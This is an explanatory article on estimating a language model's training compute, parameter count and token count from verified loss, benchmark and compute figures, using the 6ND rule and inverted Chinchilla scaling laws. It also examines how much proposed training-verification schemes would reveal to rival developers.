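# Inferring training compute and model scale from verified loss and benchmark values

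## Model scale, loss and the reasons for secrecy

A large language model is a program that predicts text. A few numbers describe one fairly well: how many learned values it contains, how much text it was trained on, how much arithmetic the training took, and how accurately it predicts text it has not seen. Researchers have published regularities, called scaling laws, that relate a model's size and amount of training to the accuracy of its predictions. Someone who learns one of these numbers can therefore estimate others, including some that the developer meant to keep secret.

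How much a loss value reveals matters once developers have to prove things about their training to outsiders. Suppose two rival companies have accepted limits on how they train AI, and one of them finishes a new model. A verifier, the party that checks claims about the training, confirms that the model's loss (its average prediction error) on an agreed text is 1.9 nats per token, and publishes that number. The verifier learns nothing else, and the model, data and code stay with the developer. Proposed schemes for verifying AI training aim for roughly this arrangement, in which a few trustworthy numbers are released and everything else stays private. The rival would like to know how big the model is, what it cost, and whether its developer has found better methods. The question is how much of this the rival can infer from the 1.9 alone.

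### Parameters, tokens and loss

A model's parameters, also called its weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Their count, N, is the usual measure of a model's size. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that releases its models' weights, reports 1.6 trillion parameters for V4-Pro in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, counting repeated passes over the same text. For V4-Pro, D is 33 trillion.

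At each position in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on a text of T tokens is

L = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T),

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came first, and so on. The natural logarithm makes the unit a nat. A loss of 1.9 nats per token means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about 15% on (geometric) average, since e^−1.9 ≈ 0.15. At a loss of 1.8 the figure would be 16.5%.

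A loss means little unless we know what text it was measured on, because some texts are easier to predict than others. It also depends on the tokenizer. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so equally good models can have different losses per token. To compare models with different tokenizers, developers convert the loss to bits per byte by dividing it by ln 2 and by the average number of bytes per token. At four bytes per token, a loss of 1.9 nats per token is about 0.69 bits per byte. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses bits per byte to compare three of DeepSeek's own models.

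Benchmarks measure something closer to what users care about than loss does. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives MMLU scores of 86.4% for GPT-4 and 70.0% for GPT-3.5.

Losses and benchmark scores often come from different stages of a model's development. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens, and the final loss in the example above is a pretraining figure. Post-training turns this base model into a useful product. For V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, using worked examples and then reinforcement learning (training by reward), and afterwards trained a single model to imitate them all. Published benchmark scores usually describe the post-trained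 model, which makes them a less reliable guide to pretraining in some cases than in others. OpenAI found that GPT-4's base and post-trained versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. Three years later, DeepSeek reports that its small V4-Flash comes close to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when allowed to write out more reasoning before answering, so a high score can also come from computation after training.

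### Counting the operations

Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A short derivation relates C to N and D.

Nearly every parameter is a weight on a connection between two units of the network. To process a token, the computer performs two operations per weight: it multiplies the value arriving at the connection by the weight, then adds the product to a running sum. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, therefore takes about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters.

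Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter so that the prediction improves. At every connection the computer now forms two products. One gives the dependence of the error on the weight, which it needs for adjusting the weight. The other gives the dependence of the error on the incoming value, which it needs for carrying the calculation back to the layer before. Each product again takes a multiplication and an addition, so the backward pass costs about 4N operations per token, twice the forward pass. Over D tokens the total is

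C ≈ (2N + 4N) × D = 6ND.

Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a public database of AI models, uses this rule to estimate training compute when developers don't report it. A developer that publishes N and D in effect publishes C too. For example, a model with 3 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens takes 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 1.8 × 10²² FLOP to train.

The 6ND rule is an approximation. Epoch AI's layer-by-layer calculation for the original 2017 Transformer, the ancestor of today's language models, gives about 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. With the model's 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion training tokens, 6ND gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, more than a third too high. Most of the gap comes from some 62 million parameters in embedding tables, which the computer looks up rather than multiplies. These tables make up a much smaller share of a large modern model. 6ND also leaves out some of the compute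 used by attention, the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to one another, because that part grows with the length of the text and involves no parameters. This omission makes the estimate lower.

A far bigger mistake is possible with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, so N in the formula has to be the number of active parameters. V4-Pro activates 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, so its pretraining took roughly 6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total count instead would make the estimate about 33 times too large.

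### Scaling laws, forwards and backwards

A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. They train models of different sizes, record the loss of each, and find that loss falls smoothly as parameters, data and compute grow. Each further improvement requires a larger increase in scale than the one before. The curve flattens towards a floor, the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data because no model can predict text perfectly.

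Developers use such curves to plan. OpenAI fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where c is the floor, to models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, the company used this fit, without any partial results from the run, to accurately predict the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. OpenAI chose to predict loss because it tends to be less noisy than other measures as compute varies.

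A reader who knows the curve can also infer compute from loss. Because the curve only falls, each loss above the floor corresponds to exactly one amount of compute. Inferring the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) requires another assumption, because a larger model trained on less text can reach the same loss as a smaller model trained on more. The usual one is that the run was compute-optimal, meaning that the developer chose the N and D that give the lowest loss for that compute.

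Inferring compute from a loss value requires the right curve. OpenAI published a graph of GPT-4's loss and those of smaller models, but it rescaled the compute axis so that GPT-4 sits at 1. Readers could see the shape of the scaling law but not how many operations any point represented.

In *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense*, a review for the Swiss defence establishment, Kucharavy, Schillaci and colleagues (2023) estimated GPT-4's scale using a scaling law that OpenAI researchers had published in 2020. They assumed that losses on code and on ordinary language are comparable. This gave about 17 trillion parameters and 28 trillion training tokens. The token count was some 20 times that of the largest training set anyone had reported, and they did not believe the estimate. They guessed instead that GPT-4 resembled a mixture-of-experts model with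 about 1.1 trillion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens. Under 6ND, the two answers differ by a factor of more than 200 in compute, and by more if only part of the smaller model is active on each token.

The assumption about code probably caused much of the error. Code is more repetitive than prose, so an unremarkable model can reach a low loss on it, and a law fitted to ordinary text would wrongly imply that the model is gigantic. This error doesn't rule out inferring scale from loss, because these readers had neither a matching text nor a matching law. A verified loss on an agreed public text would supply the first. Epoch AI rates its own estimate of GPT-4's compute as speculative, meaning it could be off by a factor of about 31 in either direction. It bases the estimate on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run.

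### What developers withhold

The GPT-4 report is the best-known refusal to disclose. In it, OpenAI declined to give further details about the architecture, "including model size", or about the hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. It cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models, but did not explain which reason applied to which detail. OpenAI said it planned to share further technical details with additional third parties, who could advise on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness. In 2020, by contrast, it had published the size of GPT-3, 175 billion parameters.

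Its competitors have since become less open too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 were released without their training code.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 kinds of disclosure. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, had disclosed the compute used in their final training run. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for basic model information, which includes model size. Some disclosure has stopped since the 2024 edition, for which AI21 Labs reported a training compute of 6 × 10²³ FLOP. A year later, it gave no figure for its newer model.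 Judging by Epoch AI's estimates, the developers that disclosed least also made the models that probably used the most compute.

The reasons for secrecy seem to be mostly commercial. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies see their investment in compute as a competitive advantage, and that copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their data. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, adds a motive for hiding model size in particular. The parameter count largely determines how much computing and memory a model needs to run, so a customer or competitor who knows it can work out what the service costs to run and compare that with the price.

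Some developers disclose these details despite the pressures to keep them secret. IBM received every point for disclosure about data, compute and methods, and DeepSeek gives V4's parameter and token counts in its technical report. Benchmark scores are much more widely disclosed, with 12 of the 13 developers publishing them, because good scores help to sell the product. A verification scheme that released a benchmark score would therefore often confirm a number the developer had already published, whereas a compute total would usually be new information.

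### Scale, efficiency and method

"How the model was trained" covers three different secrets, and a number can reveal one without revealing the others. Scale means the size of the model (N), the amount of text it processed (D) and the amount of arithmetic that took (C). Efficiency is how good a result the developer gets for its compute. Method is how the developer gets that result, including the data filters, architecture and training settings.

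Outside observers can easily confuse scale with efficiency, because both lower a model's loss and raise its benchmark scores. Nikolić points out that an observer who does not know a model's parameter count cannot tell whether its lead over a competitor comes from better algorithms, better data or more parameters.

In *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset*, the data-curation company DatologyAI (2026) ran a controlled experiment that separates scale from efficiency. It trained models with 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens each and varied only the data. Models trained on text that the company had selected and rewritten language by language scored about 17% higher, in relative terms, on tests in 13 languages than models trained on random samples of the same public collections. Every run had the same scale, about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the whole difference is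 due to efficiency.

The company's larger claim, that its models match strong public ones with 4 to 10 times less compute, is harder to interpret. In one comparison, its 3-billion-parameter model, trained with 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, beat a 1.2-billion-parameter model from Liquid AI trained with 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. But Liquid AI trained its model on 28 trillion tokens, far more than a compute-optimal run would use, which is sensible for a model that has to be cheap to run. Some of the tenfold gap therefore reflects how Liquid AI divided its compute between model size and training tokens, rather than data quality.

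DeepSeek's own models show the same thing closer to the frontier. The company lists 8 billion and 16 billion active parameters for V4.1-Flash, against 49 billion for V4-Pro, and reports that the newer base model performs comparably to the older one. It attributes this partly to better selection of training data. A rival who estimated the size of V4.1-Flash from its scores alone, using a curve fitted to the V4 generation, would think it several times larger than it is.

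The rival in the opening example can't tell whether a loss of 1.9 came from a large run by ordinary methods or a smaller run by better ones without a second number, such as the compute total. With both numbers, the rival could measure the developer's efficiency but would still not know the method. DatologyAI has published its efficiency gain and named the ingredients (model-based filtering, selection by similarity of content, synthetic rewriting), but a competitor who wanted the same gain would still have to build and tune a separate pipeline for each language.

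## What verification schemes report, and what follows by arithmetic

The verification scheme determines whether a rival ever gets both a loss and a compute total for the same model. Most published proposals would release neither. They give the verifier only a yes or no and keep everything used to reach that answer inside a sealed system. Two designs from 2026 release more. One publishes a running count of training compute, and the other shows an auditor a loss.

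### Schemes that release a verdict

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out an early scheme in detail. AI chips would copy the weights in their memory at random moments and record a hash of each copy. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes, and nobody can recover the file's contents from it. For every run, the developer would also keep a "training transcript" of the training settings, the data in order and intermediate copies of the model, but would give the verifier only hashes of these.

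To check a transcript, the developer loads the real files into a trusted cluster, a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster repeats a few stretches of the training, compares the result with the weights that the training chips recorded, and outputs "passed" or "failed". It can then test the transcript against a rule. Shavit's examples, which all need only a pass or a fail, include limits on total training compute, on benchmark performance and on the share of training steps that use reinforcement learning.

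Even this scheme leaks a little information about training scale, because the developer gives the verifier a sequence of hashes of training data points, which the verifier can count. Anyone who knows the count and roughly how long a data point is can estimate D, the number of training tokens.

Repeating parts of the training doesn't prove that a transcript is genuine, because a developer might construct a false one that passes. To catch such fakes, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point to proof-of-training-data checks from 2023. These also produce a verdict on whether the developer trained on the data it declared.

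In Baker and colleagues' own framework, developers and cloud companies would first declare which large clusters they own and what they use them for. The declarations of use would contain nearly everything a rival wants, including weights, training data, code and chip utilization figures. But they would go only into systems that protect confidentiality, such as a jointly secured cluster, and only a small amount of information, such as a compliance decision, could leave those systems.

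Baker and colleagues consider declarations of ownership less sensitive. Multiplying the number of chips by their top speed and the time available still gives an upper limit on compute. Shavit assumes 10¹⁵ operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip. At that speed, 16,384 H100s can perform at most 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. This limit covers everything the cluster does, so it gives little information about any particular model.

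In the hardware-enabled guarantees that Baker and colleagues describe, security features in the chip, or vetted devices attached to it, certify how a model was made or how it scored on an evaluation. In some versions, the hardware would block forbidden jobs. The developer can confirm in advance that a test outputs only "pass" or "fail", which leaves little room to smuggle out other information. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations of this kind with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies the same principle to fine-tuning by having a protected area of a processor repeat a block of the training and return PASS or FAIL.

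The parties can still agree to release more under these schemes. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, the verifier receives signed hashes and can later demand a disclosure "in a pre-agreed format". The disclosure could be one bit or a compute total to ten digits. The hypothetical rules that Baker and colleagues list include one requiring developers to publish the training compute of all their frontier models. What a rival learns therefore depends mostly on the wording of the rule.

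### A public compute counter

Laws such as the EU AI Act, which places extra duties on models trained with more than about 10²⁵ FLOP, rely on developers to report their own compute. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes replacing those reports with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it.

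Their design is a blueprint, and they estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. They list thirteen open problems. When they wrote, nobody had demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a full language model in the arithmetic that AI chips use.

The developer first writes an architecture specification, a machine-readable description of one complete training step. It gives the type and dimensions of every layer, the numerical precision, the optimizer, the batch size (how much text the model processes per step) and how the work is divided among chips. The developer keeps the specification private and publishes only a hash that commits the developer to the specification, the dataset and the initial weights.

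During training, the chips compute fingerprints of six intermediate results in every layer at every step, and the developer adds these to a public chain. Devices on the network cables separately fingerprint the traffic between machines, so the developer can't invent a consistent record of a run that never happened. Once the record is frozen, the auditor picks steps and individual values at random. The developer repeats those steps and proves that the values follow from the specification, weights and data it committed to. If 1% of the values in a table are wrong, the probability that a random sample of 4,605 values misses all of them is about 10⁻²⁰. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the developer's overhead at roughly 2–10% of the cost of training.

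The numbers come from what they call ex-ante attestations. Before training, the developer commits to limits on quantities such as total FLOP, tokens or GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour), and these limits are public. Each proof of a training step then carries a public counter,

F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step(t),

where F(t) is the compute used up to step t and F_step(t) is the compute of that step, which the proof calculates from the private specification. If F(t) exceeds the limit, the developer can't produce a valid proof. The same method works for tokens or any other quantity that only grows.

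The public record also includes the length of the training run and the auditor's verdict. It does not include loss on unseen text, so this design would not produce the figure of 1.9 nats per token in the opening example. A variant that runs once, after training, could certify a benchmark score.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say an outsider can infer only the number of layers, from the length of the chain, and the model's approximate scale, from regulatory filings or the storage the scheme requires. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of a 405-billion-parameter model takes 810 gigabytes. They add that the regulatory regimes they have in mind already require disclosure of both the number of layers and the scale.

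That addresses concerns about disclosure to regulators better than concerns about disclosure to rivals, because a regulator may receive a compute figure in confidence, whereas this developer posts its hashes and limits to a public ledger. The counter also gives a much more precise estimate of size than "approximate scale" implies.

### A loss with a public architecture

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a developer carried out each training step correctly from proofs about a property of the finished model. The second kind takes much less computation, because the amount needed doesn't grow with the length of training. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a proof of this kind for loss. The developer first commits to its weights by publishing a fingerprint of them. The auditor chooses the test text only after this, so the developer cannot tune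 the model to it. The developer then runs the model on the text and proves that the resulting loss is correct.

The auditor accepts the result if the loss falls within a band agreed beforehand, but also sees the loss itself. This loss is a sum over the text, and dividing it by the number of predicted tokens gives the usual average. The proof uses a copy of the model with its weights rounded to integers, so the verified loss may differ slightly from the original model's. In tests of the main operations on 512 tokens of text, proving took 41–59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion.

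This protocol hides the weights but not the architecture, so an auditor can calculate the parameter count without a scaling law. For example, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list the dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta has released. Each layer has two attention matrices of 16,384 × 16,384 numbers, two more of 16,384 × 1,024, and three feed-forward matrices of 16,384 × 53,248, for a total of 3.19 billion parameters per layer. The model's 126 layers therefore hold 401.6 billion parameters. Two tables that convert 128,256 possible tokens to and from vectors add 4.2 billion, bringing the total to 405.8 billion.

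| Scheme | What it releases | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Pass or fail; hashes, whose number hints at the amount of data | Verifier |
| Proof-of-training-data checks | Verdict on whether the declared data are genuine | Verifier |
| Hardware-enabled guarantees | Evaluation result, often only pass or fail | Verifier |
| Baker and colleagues | Compliance decisions; declarations of chip ownership | Verifier, in confidence |
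| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Limits on FLOP, tokens or GPU-hours; running FLOP counter; number of steps and layers | Anyone |
| Liang and colleagues | Architecture; loss on text the auditor chose | Auditor, and anyone who receives the proof |

### Size from compute and tokens

When the architecture is private, a compute total and a token count are enough to recover the size of a dense model. Rearranging C ≈ 6ND gives

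N ≈ C / (6D).

Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 15.6 trillion tokens, so

N ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ / (6 × 15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.06 × 10¹¹,

or 406 billion parameters. The true figure is 405 billion. Any two of the three quantities give the third in the same way. An auditor who had counted the parameters from a public architecture, for example, could use a compute total to find the number of training tokens.

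The agreement here is not quite a fair test, because Meta probably calculated its compute total with the same 6ND rule. A count of every operation would also include the part of attention that involves no parameters. For a conventional model, this raises the total by a fraction of about s/(6d), where s is the length of the training texts and d is the model's width, meaning the length of the vectors that pass between its layers. With texts of 8,192 tokens and Llama's width of 16,384, the increase is about 8%. A rival who ignored it would estimate roughly 440 billion parameters, which is still close, and one who guessed the text length could correct for it.

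### Size from a single step

The counter reveals something even if the developer never publishes a token count. Each step processes one batch, so if B is the number of tokens in a batch, the counter rises by about

F_step ≈ 6 × N × B.

Proofs exist only for the steps the auditor picked, but two proofs are enough to calculate the counter's average rise per step. This is the difference between the two counter values divided by the number of steps between them.

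Suppose the counter rises by 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per step. Dividing by 6 gives the parameter count times the batch size in tokens, N × B ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁸. The batch size is in the private specification, so the rival has to guess it. A batch of 8 million tokens would imply 812 billion parameters, 16 million would imply 406 billion, and 32 million would imply 203 billion. Developers tend to choose round batch sizes, which leaves a short list of candidates. If the developer has also committed to a token limit, each proof includes a running token count as well, so the rival can calculate N by dividing one step's FLOP by six times its tokens.

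A change in the counter's pace can also reveal a change in batch size, a training setting that the design is supposed to keep private. The number of parameters stays fixed during an ordinary run, so if the counter's rise per step doubles, the developer has almost certainly doubled the batch size.

The public layer count then helps a rival estimate the model's width. In a conventional Transformer of width d, each layer has about 12d² parameters, with 4d² in attention and 8d² in the feed-forward part. A rival who had worked out that a 126-layer model has 406 billion parameters would assign 3.22 billion to each layer and estimate a width of about 16,400. The true width of Llama, the model in this example, is 16,384. Its layers divide their parameters differently, but the total per layer, 11.9d², is almost the same.

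An exact counter might reveal even more. The compute of a step is a sum of products of the layer dimensions and the batch size, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' formula includes no rounding. A rival could list plausible architectures, calculate the exact number of operations for each, and discard those that don't match the reported count. How far this would narrow the list depends on how unusual the real design is, and nobody seems to have tried it.

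### Limits, totals and active parameters

All of these calculations assume that the published figures are what the developer really used. A limit only says that the true figure is no higher. If Meta had committed to a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, a rival who treated the limit as the total would have estimated 1.07 trillion parameters, 2.6 times too many. When the limits on compute and tokens are both loose, the errors partly cancel, because the estimate equals

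true N × (compute limit / compute used) / (token limit / tokens used).

A developer that sets both limits 20% above its plans therefore does not hide the model's size. To mislead a rival, it would have to set one limit much further above its plans than the other.

Limits on GPU-hours are harder to use. At Shavit's speed for the H100, 25 million GPU-hours could deliver at most 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, and at 40% of top speed the total would be 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The rival has to guess that percentage, which Baker and colleagues would include in the confidential declarations.

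The running counter in the June 2026 design largely removes the protection that a loose compute limit offers. A proof for the last step shows the compute used, whatever the limit was. Without that proof, a rival can estimate the total by multiplying the average increase per step in earlier proofs by the number of steps, which is public. Rounding the counter, or proving only that it stays below the limit, would restore some of the protection.

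For mixture-of-experts models, C / (6D) gives only the number of active parameters, which is about 3% of the total for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. To find the total, a rival would need different evidence, such as how many obscure factual questions the model answers correctly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have not yet extended their design to such models, but they expect the work each proof requires to scale with active compute as well.

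## Estimating parameters and compute from a final loss

A reader can calculate a model's size from its compute and token count, but to work from a loss, they need a scaling law with numerical values for its constants. The usual choice is the Chinchilla law, which comes from researchers at DeepMind. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) call its form arguably the most popular one for fitting scaling laws.

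### The formula and its constants

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed that a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, reaches a loss of

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss, the second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on only D tokens. In this law, the two penalties are independent, so doubling the data reduces the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one.

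To find the five constants, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then searched for the constants that brought the logarithms of predicted and measured loss closest together across all the runs. They limited the weight of large errors so that a few odd runs would not dominate the result. Such a search can settle on constants that are better than nearby values but not the best overall, so they repeated it from a grid of 4,500 starting points and kept the best fit.

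Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI later found, in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), that the published constants fit the data badly. They had to reconstruct the measurements from a chart in the original paper. The position of each dot gave a model's size and training compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They refitted the same formula to 240 of the recovered runs, leaving out five with extremely little data for their size.

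| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The original search stopped too early, as one of its lead authors confirmed. The paper also rounded β to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The more precise figures in the table come from comments in the paper's source file.

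The Chinchilla model itself, which gave the law its name, makes a convenient test case. It has 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. With the refitted constants,

A/N^α = 482.01 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 ≈ 0.0815,

B/D^β = 2085.43 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658 ≈ 0.0752,

L ≈ 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 ≈ 1.974.

The original constants give 1.921 for the same model. Despite this small difference, a reader who used the original constants to work backwards from 1.974, assuming a compute-optimal run, would estimate 21 billion parameters instead of about 70 billion. All calculations below use the refitted constants and, except where noted, treat them as exact.

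The constants are also specific to one tokenizer and one text, DeepMind's own training mixture. If a verifier measured loss on some other agreed text, a rival would have to train a series of small models, measure their losses on that text and fit new constants. The resulting estimate of N would depend on how the rival counted parameters in those small models. However, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts behind the original fit could be read in three ways, differing by up to 15%, and that the choice made no meaningful difference to the fitted constants.

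Mixture-of-experts models are more of a problem because the fit describes dense models. Applying it to a mixture-of-experts model gives the size of a dense model with the same loss. That size needn't match either the active or the total parameter count.

### One loss fits many models

The formula has two unknowns, N and D, and a loss supplies only one equation. Every loss therefore corresponds to a whole curve of possible models. These are some of the models with a loss of 1.974:

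| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 16.2 trillion | 810 | 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 140 billion | 0.79 trillion | 5.7 | 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 280 billion | 0.54 trillion | 1.9 | 9.1 × 10²³ FLOP |

The parameter counts in the table vary by a factor of 14, but the compute varies by a factor of only 3.3. A loss alone therefore gives a much better estimate of compute than of size. Near the middle of the curve, a developer can change the size considerably with little extra compute. The blog Educating Silicon calculated from the refitted law that a model with half the compute-optimal number of parameters needs about 2.5 times the tokens, but only 1.26 times the compute, to reach the same loss.

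The loss also sets hard minimums for parameters and training tokens. The size penalty can't exceed the reducible loss, L − E, even with unlimited data, so N must be at least [A/(L − E)]^(1/α). For a loss of 1.974, that is about 11 billion parameters. The same reasoning gives a minimum of about 190 billion training tokens. Neither quantity has a maximum, because a developer could always train inefficiently, using a huge model and very little text.

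The ends of the curve are the least reliable part. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, trained and analysed large grids of models at Meta and found that the Chinchilla law's errors reach several percent where N and D are most unbalanced. Size and data do interact slightly, contrary to the law's assumption. Their correction adds one constant, k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

To invert this version, a reader can raise L − E to the power 1/k and then follow the steps for the original law with the new constants.

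To get from the curve to a single model, the rival needs a second fact.

### When the token count or the size is known

Suppose the verifier also publishes D. The data penalty is then known, and whatever remains of the reducible loss must be the size penalty:

A/N^α = L − E − B/D^β.

Solving for N gives

N = [A / (L − E − B/D^β)]^(1/α).

For the Chinchilla example, the bracketed term is 482.01 / (1.974 − 1.8172 − 0.0752). Raising it to the power 1/0.3478 gives about 70 billion parameters, as expected.

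This estimate is very sensitive to small errors in the loss, because the calculation subtracts two numbers from L that add up to almost all of it. In this case, subtracting them from a loss of 1.974 leaves only 0.0815. If the reported loss is 0.01 too high, the remainder rises to 0.0915 and the estimate falls to 50 billion parameters; if it is 0.01 too low, the estimate rises to 102 billion. An uncertainty of half a percent either way in the loss leaves the rival unsure of the model's size by a factor of two.

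For small errors, the general rule is

change in N (%) ≈ −(1/α) × change in the size penalty (%),

and 1/α is about 2.9. An error of 0.01 is 12% of the size penalty in this example, so it moves N by roughly 35%.

The same method works when N is known and D is secret. That is the position of an auditor under Liang and colleagues' protocol, which makes the architecture public and proves a loss:

D = [B / (L − E − A/N^α)]^(1/β).

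An auditor who knew Chinchilla's parameter count, 70 billion, and its loss to within 0.01 would estimate that it was trained on between 1.0 and 2.1 trillion tokens. Multiplying by 6N gives between 4.2 × 10²³ and 8.7 × 10²³ FLOP. A protocol designed to show only that a model predicts text well can therefore also reveal its training compute to within a factor of about 1.5. This holds only if the developer's methods are about as efficient as those used to train the models that the constants were fitted to.

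### When the compute total is known

A compute total looks like the most valuable second fact, since it limits N and D together. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the law leaves N as the only unknown:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β.

But as N grows at fixed compute, the second term falls and the third rises, so the loss falls and then rises. Hoffmann and colleagues found this pattern in experiments at nine compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At each budget, they varied the model size and adjusted the number of tokens to keep compute constant.

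Because of the valley, most losses at a given compute fit two model sizes. With Chinchilla's compute of 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP, a loss of 1.980, which is slightly worse than the best possible, fits either a model with about 33 billion parameters trained on 2.9 trillion tokens or one with about 159 billion parameters trained on 0.6 trillion tokens. The rival can't determine from the loss alone which is right. General knowledge of the industry might help, since a developer that serves many customers has good reason to prefer the smaller model.

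Near the minimum loss for a given compute budget, where a careful developer would aim, the loss is even less useful for estimating model size because it hardly changes with N. Every model from 27 to 197 billion parameters trained with Chinchilla's compute has a loss within 0.01 of the minimum. A rival who knows the loss to within 0.01 could therefore estimate the model's size less precisely from the total compute than from the token count.

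Some combinations of loss and compute have no solution, because the loss is lower than the reference methods could have reached with that much compute. The rival then learns something about the developer's efficiency but can't use these constants to estimate model size.

### When the run is assumed to be compute-optimal

If the verifier publishes only a loss, the assumption of a compute-optimal run still singles out one point on the curve of possible models.

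To find the point, imagine moving a little compute from data to size. At fixed compute, raising N by 1% means lowering D by about 1%. The size penalty then shrinks by about α% of itself and the data penalty grows by about β% of itself. The developer gains from the change until the two effects cancel, which happens when

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

At that point the size penalty makes up a fixed share of the reducible loss, β/(α + β), or about 51%, and the data penalty makes up the rest. The rival can therefore split the reducible loss without knowing N or D, and solve for each:

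N = [(α + β) × A / (β × (L − E))]^(1/α),

D = [(α + β) × B / (α × (L − E))]^(1/β).

Multiplying the two together and by 6 gives the compute. Since N varies as (L − E)^(−1/α) and D as (L − E)^(−1/β),

C ∝ (L − E)^(−1/γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β) ≈ 0.178.

Seen the other way round, the reducible loss on the compute-optimal path falls as C^−γ. This is the same kind of curve as the L(C) = aC^b + c in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, with c equal to E and b equal to −γ. With the refitted constants, and C in FLOP, it is

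L ≈ 1.8172 + 2708 × C^−0.1783.

For a loss of 1.974, these formulas give about 73 billion parameters, 1.34 trillion tokens and 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. These estimates are very close to the real Chinchilla's values, because its developers designed it to be compute-optimal.

Epoch AI used this conversion in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023). It estimated the losses of models in 36 sizes from their parameters and training data, then expressed each loss as the compute that an optimal training run would need to reach it. This put models with very different ratios of data to size on a single scale.

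The compute-optimal path crosses each curve of equal loss at the point that needs the least compute. If the developer departed from the path in either direction, it used more compute than the rival estimated. The rival's estimate is therefore a lower limit, as long as the developer's methods are no better than those behind the constants.

The size estimate has no such limit and can be too high or too low. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The refitted law predicts a loss of about 2.000 for it. A rival who saw that loss and assumed a compute-optimal run would infer 47 billion parameters, about a sixth of the true number, and 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the true compute.

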